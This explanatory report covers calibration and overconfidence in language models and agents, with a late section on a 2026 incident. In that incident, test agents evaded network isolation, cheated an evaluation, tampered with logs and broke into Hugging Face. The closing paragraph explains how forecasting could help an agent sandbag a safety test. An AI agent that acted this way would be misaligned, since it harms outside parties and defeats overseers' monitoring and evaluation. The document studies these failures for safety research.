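More varied training corrected the CoinRun agent's behavior, and large language models have had more varied training than almost any other learned model. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a collection that covers much of the public web. If gaps in the training data were the main cause of misplaced confidence, language models should show little of it, because their data has so few gaps.

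It is hard to say what lies outside such a collection. Developers rarely publish it, and nobody could read it all. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for unfamiliar questions:

- Rare facts. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is so hard that some of the models described below get only 5% right.
- Subjects missing from a later stage of training, such as trivia for a model that practised stating its confidence only on mathematics.
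- Languages with far less text on the web than English.
- Events after the date on which the training text ends.

When a question is about an event after the training data ends, the answer is missing from the data, but the type of question may still be familiar. Training text that ends in 2024 cannot include the result of the 2026 World Cup final, but it includes the results of many earlier finals. By contrast, the answer to a question about a rare fact may have appeared once in the training text without the model retaining it.

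A question can also be familiar from one stage of training but not from another. For example, a model trained first on web text and then on mathematics problems will have seen trivia only in the first stage. Most of the experiments below change the later stage, because that is the one researchers control.

### Where to find a language model's confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter is a natural measure of confidence.

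When a model answers in its own words, the probability of an answer is split among the different ways to word it. Suppose a model asked for the first American president gives "Washington" 40%, "George Washington" 35% and a full sentence naming him 15%. Together these give Washington 90%, although no single wording has more than 40%. Researchers therefore draw many answers from the model, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence.

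A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the model generates that number as text, and it may not match the token probabilities behind the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true".

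These measures can differ widely on one answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that names a number in that range at random is right 74% of the time. Yet each number has a probability of only 1%, and two sampled answers agree 1% of the time. If a model has instead learned a common misconception, every sample may give the same wrong answer, with 100% agreement and 0% accuracy.

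Agreement is still attractive because it can be measured without an answer key. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) estimate it from as few as two responses to each of many questions. They pool these pairs to find how often answers with a given score agree. The method then predicts agreement for a new question from one response. They prove that its confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows. The proof does not limit the remaining error, which is the gap between agreement and correctness.

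The motivating example is a multilingual mathematics tutor on a phone, which has to decide when to refer a pupil to a teacher. Agreement tracked correctness well across 36 combinations of model and dataset, one of which covered mathematics in eight languages. But the proof assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so its guarantee does not cover a tutor adjusted on English problems and then used in Indonesian.

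### Calibration before post-training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If 70% of similar passages continue one way, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 70%. Training therefore pushes token probabilities towards frequencies in the text.

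Kadavath and colleagues tested whether this carries over to questions with right and wrong answers. Their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration generally improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. To be well calibrated, the model had to see the lettered options before choosing. Calibration suffered when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely even after seeing examples of its use.

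Calibration also extends to the meaning of longer answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that a base model should be calibrated in this sense if it can easily predict, before writing, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. The theory also predicts that calibration will fail when a model reasons at length before answering, because the model can't predict where the reasoning will lead. Experiments on question answering supported both claims.

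*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* treats this kind of calibration as one measure of how close a model's output is to the distribution of its training text. The good results on base models are therefore evidence only about questions resembling that text, though these cover an enormous range. The measure also relies on sampling, and the paper notes that other kinds of calibration may behave differently.

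### What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined one such model, trained on human preferences, and it seemed very badly calibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the model's scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

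The best-known example of the same change is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, cite the report for the finding that base models are often reasonably calibrated but frequently become overconfident once developers train them on human preferences. They are less hopeful than Kadavath and colleagues about fixing this with temperature scaling, the same correction that image researchers use, because a temperature fitted to one subject often fails on another. Kadavath and colleagues' earlier success with it involved one model and three tests.

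In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 15 chat models more than 21,000 multiple-choice questions in two phrasings and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. Most of the models gave probabilities above 95% to groups of answers that were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were not better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07).

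The probabilities still carried information. Suppose a model gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a cutoff at 85% separates right from wrong perfectly. To measure this, Plaut and colleagues used the C-statistic, which here is the chance that a right answer has a higher probability than a wrong one (50% for guessing). These figures are from an earlier version of the paper, with 14 models:

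| Model | Questions right | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

More accurate models were generally better at this, with a correlation of 0.83. Post-training therefore distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

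Plaut and colleagues base their claim that post-training damages calibration on a comparison with Kadavath and colleagues' base models. They didn't measure the change from base model to chat model directly, because many base models did not answer in the required format. Xie and colleagues made a more direct but narrower observation. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on a set of science questions, calibration was best early on, and further fine-tuning made it worse while adding little accuracy.

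### Grading that rewards guessing

Many developers now train models on problems that a program can mark. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns an average reward of p and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1%.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering earns

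p − c × (1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with c = 2, more than 67%. Plaut and colleagues scored their chat models under both penalties and let them abstain when the probability of the chosen letter fell below a cutoff. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a cutoff that substantially improved the scores.

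A developer who wants a percentage, not just a decision to answer or abstain, needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to an honest probability. The squared error is one. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the confidence the model states. A common reward is

z − (z − q)²

Its average value is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p. Here is what a model with a 30% chance of being right earns on average:

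| Stated confidence | Reward for correctness only | Correctness minus squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The correctness-only reward doesn't depend on the percentage the model states, so it doesn't train the model to state an accurate one. Some penalties wouldn't help either. If the developer subtracted the absolute difference between z and q instead of its square, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating 100% whenever p was above one half and 0% whenever it was below.

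The first term in the combined reward is also necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while a model that was right 30% of the time and stated 30% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.21. With both terms, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct receives an average reward of p², which rises as the model becomes more accurate.

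Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, measured how the correctness-only reward affects stated confidence. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on six other sets of questions, about science, general knowledge and multi-step reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on mathematics fell from 42% to 32%. Accuracy rose by 11 points, and the figures imply that average confidence stayed close to 98%, so the error fell because the model gave more correct answers rather than because it became less confident.

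On the other subjects, accuracy fell by 4 points and the calibration error rose from 34% to 48%. The error on those subjects also rose for the other two models, though by only a point for one of them. Correctness-only training thus harmed calibration mostly outside mathematics, the subject it covered, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have missed most of the harm.

### From mathematics to other subjects

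Rewards that include confidence can prevent much of this damage. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering.

The model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence after answering have different targets. The first can depend only on the question, so its target is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 16 attempts, the target is 37.5% for all 16. The second has a target of 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Both are scored by squared error, and the model also gets a point for a right answer.

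The researchers then tested the models on subjects missing from this training. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions and TriviaQA contains trivia. The figures are calibration errors for the confidence stated after answering:

| Model and reward | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 21.1% | 60.9% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7B, CALIBER | 2.8% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 29.6% |
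| 30B, correctness only | 16.2% | 40.0% | 41.8% | 94.2% |
| 30B, CALIBER | 2.2% | 2.5% | 11.1% | 39.9% |

Calibration training on mathematics clearly helped on other subjects too. On GPQA, the larger model was almost as well calibrated as on mathematics, although it got only 58% of the questions right, compared with 82% on mathematics. The training lowered accuracy on mathematics by only one to two percentage points.

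On SimpleQA, both models were right about 5% of the time. The larger model's calibration error was 39.9%, so its average confidence was between 35% and 45%. That is much lower than the 89% or more implied by correctness-only training, but still far too high for its accuracy. The smaller model was better calibrated, but the two models also differ in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

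One rival method in the same comparison, which asks for confidence only before reasoning, shows how a good calibration score can mislead. For the larger model, its calibration error on mathematics was 2.3%, almost the best of all. But its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy and calibration error together suggest an average confidence of about 80% on all four sets of questions:

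| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 2.3% | 80.5% |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 19.0% | 80.4% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 18.3% | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 75.6% | 80.5% |

The model had apparently learned its usual success rate on mathematics and gave that rate as its confidence on every question. This resembles the image networks whose outputs drifted to a constant, except that this model gave nearly the same figure on familiar questions too.

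Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that confidence before reasoning had to match the single answer and confidence afterwards had to match the overall success rate. For the smaller model, this made almost no difference on mathematics, where the error was 2.4% with the swapped targets and 2.8% with the original ones. On SimpleQA, the error was 52.9% with the swapped targets and 29.6% with the original ones. As with the copies of ResNet-50, tests on familiar data could not show which version would have the lower error on unfamiliar data.

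Lee and Lee have the model rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is right, it falls with the squared difference between the two confidences. Compared with the plain reward of correctness minus squared error, this lowered the average calibration error on other subjects from 22% to 17% for Qwen3-8B and from 28% to 19% for a Llama model.

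For two of the three models, the trained version's calibration error was slightly larger on mathematics than on the other subjects. The mathematics tests included competition problems, so confidence may also be unreliable within a familiar subject when the questions are harder than those in training.

Jin and colleagues try to improve transfer using held-out questions without labels. They train the model to spread its probabilities more evenly on these questions while keeping its performance on the labelled training set. They report particularly clear gains outside the training domain. The method works because these models are usually overconfident. Spreading the probabilities too far would make them underconfident, and it is impossible to tell from the spread alone when to stop.

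### Why the direction of the error can flip

Language models are mostly overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but calibration training can reverse this. Kadavath and colleagues trained a base model to predict, before answering a question, whether its answer would be correct. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated.

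On other tasks, the model's predictions of whether it could answer were mostly too low. The worst case was a story-completion test, where the model predicted it would fail on almost every question. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. The predictions were still informative. On arithmetic, they were even better than on trivia at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. They also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, so the model was responding to more than the style of the question.

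Adding arithmetic, programming and story completion to the training cut the Brier score on story completion to 0.108. The researchers then tested both versions on school mathematics problems, which neither had trained on. The version trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on them. The version trained on all four tasks was better calibrated overall but overconfident, so a correction for the first version's underconfidence would have made the second version's error worse.

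### A training choice, where someone can check the answers

Chat models inherit the broad training of their base models and often lose calibration during a much narrower later stage, so lack of breadth cannot be the main reason they are overconfident. That stage can also do less harm to calibration. Plaut and colleagues found much lower calibration errors in the Llama 3.1 chat models than in the Llama 3 ones, although accuracy was very similar. Together with the transfer from mathematics to science and trivia, this is good evidence that calibration on ordinary questions now depends largely on how developers choose to train their models.

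The evidence is weaker for the most capable systems. No model in the calibration-training experiments had more than 52 billion parameters. Plaut and colleagues could not include OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because the company's interface did not provide their token probabilities. In the calibration-training experiments, the researchers who invented each method also ran the comparisons.

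The training also requires answers that can be checked. Finlay and colleagues used problems with numerical solutions because a program can check them reliably. Developers have no similar way to check a prediction about whether an unusual combination of drugs will harm a patient with a rare disease, or they may have to wait years for the answer. They can't compute the squared error on such questions, so they have to hope that calibration learned on other questions carries over. It carried over only partly to SimpleQA, even though those questions have known answers that developers could add to the training.

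Overconfidence is hard to detect when few answers can be checked. Suppose a hospital can check 50 of a model's answers about rare drug combinations, each with a stated confidence of 99%, and decides to trust the model if at most one is wrong. If the true accuracy is 95%, the model makes five times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies, but it still has a 28% chance of passing the test.

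## Language-model agents judging the risk of their own actions

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, programs that let it edit files, send messages, make payments or control devices. After each call it receives a result and chooses its next step. A wrong tool call takes effect at once, often before anyone has looked at it, whereas a wrong answer about a drug does harm only if somebody acts on it.

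### Long runs, late feedback and lasting effects

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Small errors in confidence also compound. If the agent states 99% confidence in each step but is right only 97% of the time, its stated confidences still multiply to about 37%, but its true chance is about 5%.

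Real steps are not independent, so in runs of 100 steps, a 99% success rate per step is compatible with any success rate for whole runs from 0 to 99%. The rate is 99% if the agent misreads one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, and 0 if every run contains exactly one mistake, at a random step. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove that multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong figure for the whole run even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated. If one mistake makes others more likely, multiplying the true success rates of the steps gives too low a figure, so this kind of dependence can't explain why agents overestimate their chances. In one of their tests, with chains of four questions, overconfidence about single questions had about ten times as much effect as dependence between them.

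Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps and notices and undoes nine in ten of its failures, its effective success rate rises to 99.9% per step, which gives it a 90% chance of completing 100 steps. But it has to learn of the failure in time, and the step has to be reversible, like deleting a line of code rather than sending a payment.

Lin and colleagues measured how often agents recover in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planning program calculates after each step how far the agent is from its goal. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 512 times. In the runs with at least one step away from the goal, the earliest such step came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's stated confidence in it averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of them succeeded. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B,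 gave similar results. (Hard tasks probably produce both early mistakes and failed runs, so the mistakes may not have caused all the failures.)

### Forecasts of success

An agent that could tell in advance which tasks it would fail could decline them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this ability in three experiments. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the other two families showed no such trend.

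Their next experiment made failure costly. A model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failed one. It saw the result of each job it accepted before deciding on the next. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which makes the average profit per offer

0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

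A model that accepts every task earns nothing on average, however well it can rank the tasks. A model that accepts 60% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns an average of 10 cents per offer.

By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more selective but no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before and made roughly no profit. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some became less so. Their decisions were broadly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the poor results came mainly from those estimates.

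The last experiment used 499 longer tasks from real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, Barkan and colleagues asked the agent to estimate its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents got to know the tasks. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

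In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code. In another version, they told the copy to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
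|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts barely separated successes from failures, with a C-statistic between 51% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. For all three models, it was slightly higher before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewing copy had more information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the predicted chance of success rose from 45% to 82% after the copy saw the code, but the code failed.

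Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts of success by almost the same amount on solved and failed tasks, which corrected its average forecast but didn't help identify which code was wrong. The other two models lowered their forecasts more on failed tasks, though again the difference could be chance. Agreement between the models was not a sign of accuracy either. Before attempting the tasks, all three predicted the same result for 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

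### Doubt in the middle of a run

Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to forecast their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while its actual success rate was 27%. An agent can therefore go from overconfident to underconfident within a run. The drop in confidence was little use as a warning of failure, because it was larger on tasks the model solved (46 percentage points) than on tasks it failed (38).

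These declines seem to conflict with the growing overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in Claude models. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for a forecast, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to check the work so far for signs of confusion.

Lin and colleagues also asked agents to forecast their chance of success at every step of a task. They used the household tasks and questions that required looking up several facts. Each gap is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs still in progress, in percentage points.

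| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in a run | Gap late in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but worse calibrated, though its figure for late steps rests on only 13 forecasts. For Qwen2.5-32B, a standard correction fitted to all the forecasts together cut the overall calibration error from 12.5% to 2.8%. It left the late overconfidence almost unchanged because it treated a 70% forecast at the first step the same as one at the sixth.

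Some of the late overconfidence arises because harder tasks take longer. In the household experiments, Qwen3.5-9B finished the easiest kind of task in 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest kind took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An agent that always stated its overall success rate would therefore look overconfident late in a run, because most of the runs still going by then will fail. A calibrated agent would lower its forecast as time passed. In these experiments, a formula that used only the number of steps taken predicted success better than either model's stated forecasts. A timer was also among the best ways to decide when the CoinRun agent should ask for help.

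A separate program can also monitor an agent's run and predict whether it will succeed. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a predictor trained on the records of some agents and applied to one it had not seen. Across ten agents, large errors in the predictor's confidence persisted in only two cases, at about 14 percentage points for predicted successes of GPT-5 mini and 11 for predicted failures of Claude Opus 4.6. A second set of tasks did not confirm this pattern. Such a predictor might give a better warning than the agent itself, but a developer would need to check it on each new agent.

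These tasks were all ordinary programming, look-up and household problems, and the studies did not measure how much each one differed from the models' training data. The results show that agents can be badly overconfident on difficult work, whether or not the work is unfamiliar.

### Judging harm, and permission to quit

An agent can succeed at its task and still do harm. Suppose a user asks it to clear a folder that holds the only copy of the company's accounts. The agent may be correct to forecast a 99% chance of success, but deleting the files would be a disaster. Developers therefore also need to know whether an agent notices that an action could be harmful.

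Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 144 scenarios in which a harmless request leaves out something important. In one, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery but doesn't provide enough detail to identify the right person. The scenarios covered areas including banking, health records, door locks and traffic control. One language model simulated the tools, and another scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

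Each of 12 models worked under three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions did not mention quitting. Another version allowed the agent to quit at any time. The strictest version ordered it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

Permission alone raised safety by an average of 0.17 and hardly changed helpfulness. The orders raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These averages hide large differences between models:

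| Model | Safety, ordinary | Safety, permission | Safety, orders | Runs quit under orders | Change in helpfulness under orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% | +0.03 |

For the six proprietary models, the orders raised safety by 0.64 and lowered helpfulness by about 0.10. Most of the open models rarely quit and became only slightly safer. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a strong tendency to finish the task, and that permission alone does not overcome it. Grading that rewards guessing could contribute to this tendency.

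A higher safety score does not by itself show that an agent recognised danger. Suppose quitting always scores 3. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit 72% of the runs at random and behaved as before in the rest, its average would have been

0.72 × 3 + 0.28 × 1.01 = 2.44

which is higher than the 2.22 it achieved. The same calculation gives GPT-5 an average of 1.93, below its actual 2.11. GPT-5 therefore seems either to have quit the more dangerous runs or to have acted more carefully in the others.

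The small loss of helpfulness may also be particular to this test. The researchers built every scenario around a possible risk, and most models averaged only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness even without the added instructions. Bonagiri and colleagues think the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. In ordinary use, most requests are safe, and an agent that took the instructions literally would abandon many of them, because it can hardly ever rule out every negative consequence. The experiment shows that developers can make some agents much more cautious with a few sentences of instructions, but it does not measure how much useful work those agents would refuse outside the test.

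### Agents that attacked a real company

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents got around controls meant to cut them off from the internet and communicated through unauthorized channels. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents accessed the systems of a Modal Labs customer and a user's account at a service OpenAI did not name.

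Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

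According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

Three different beliefs could have led an agent to attack Hugging Face:

- It took the company's systems for part of the exercise. It was then wrong about its situation, like a van's program that takes black ice for a wet road.
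- It knew that the systems were real but thought that breaking into them would do little or no harm.
- It recognised that the attack was harmful or forbidden and went on anyway.

The attempts to tamper with logs suggest that at least some agents knew they were breaking the test's rules, but not that they knew they were harming a real company. A student can cheat in an exam while believing that the company in the exam question is fictional. An agent may also never have considered whether Hugging Face was real, in which case it made no estimate of harm. Similarly, the agents in the quitting experiment often carried on until their instructions told them to consider the consequences.

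OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. It also concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. That description fits both an agent that recognised the harm and one that ignored the limits of a test it believed to be entirely artificial, so it does not settle which of the three beliefs the agents held. With about 700 attackers, different agents may have held different beliefs. It would help to rerun the test in a closed simulation, with instructions that state plainly which systems belong to outsiders. If the agents then left those systems alone, mistaken belief would be the more likely explanation.

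The investigators had good access, though not from the start. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps. The investigators also say that, apart from the cases they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. Even complete transcripts may not show what an agent believed, because its written reasoning, like its stated confidence, may not match whatever determined its actions.

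People misjudged the danger too. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), written after the event, claims that the guardrails on the company's own public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, a monitor could have detected the danger from the agents' actions, whatever the agents believed.

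### Will more capable agents correct themselves?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that overconfidence will not matter in the most dangerous future systems, though others disagree. They reason that an agent able to cause a catastrophe would have to be good at learning from its mistakes, and that being too confident about everything is a mistake that is easy to notice and to correct, since the agent only has to lower its estimates. An agent that failed to do this would keep wasting effort on plans that don't work, making it less capable and so less dangerous.

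Others reply that an agent can be highly capable but poorly calibrated, as many successful people are. It can correct its estimates only where it can find out what happened, and it may not check subjects that have never mattered to it before. Developers may also leave the flaw unfixed even when a remedy exists. The optimists accept that agents could make poor predictions where they have little data, but they doubt that a capable agent would remain overconfident about everything.

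The evidence supports the optimists' claim that average overconfidence is easy to remove where outcomes are known. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a simple formula fitted to known results reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 1%, compared with 30% when the model looked for bugs. Some Claude models in the job experiment also became less overconfident after only a few failures.

But agents did not reliably make this correction by themselves. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts after failing half the time. The experiment gave each model only nine offers, so it is weak evidence about an agent that could study thousands of its own results. More capable models were less overconfident in the Claude family but not in the other families. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that smaller models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of task and larger ones on difficult tasks.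 If that pattern holds, improved models would still tend to be overconfident on difficult tasks, which people will increasingly give to agents.

Lowering every estimate also does not tell an agent which of its plans will fail. For Llama-3.1-8B in the simulated household, Lin and colleagues' correction brought the calibration error to zero by replacing nearly every forecast with 11%, the average success rate across all the points at which they had asked for a forecast. The corrected forecasts were no longer overconfident overall, but they were useless for deciding when to stop or identifying which actions were dangerous.

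The argument that errors persist without feedback is strongest for rare harms. Suppose an agent estimates that a type of action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. After 500 such actions, there is a 61% chance that none has caused serious damage, which would leave the agent with no mistake to learn from. A capable agent might apply what it had learned about its overconfidence in programming to its estimates of harm. Calibration training on mathematics did carry over to science and trivia, but only partly to rare facts. Claude Opus 4.5's doubts in the middle of a run also show that estimates can become too low.

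It is harder to judge whether developers would fix the problem. They have a commercial reason to, because customers want agents that can predict when they are likely to fail. But CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI therefore did not stop a dangerous tendency in time, even with an alert weeks before the attack. That tendency was not overconfidence, though, and more accurate forecasts would not have improved the behaviour of an agent that identified the harm and continued.

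Better forecasts could make an agent with harmful aims more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed action during a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that can predict its failures is more useful to a criminal. They add that better forecasts could also help an agent that deliberately underperforms on a safety test to hide its abilities. Suppose it wants to get 50 of 100 questions right and believes that it succeeds on 90% of those it seriously attempts. It attempts 56 and deliberately fails the rest. If its true success rate is 60%, it gets only about 34 right, and a score that far below what its developers expect is easier to notice.
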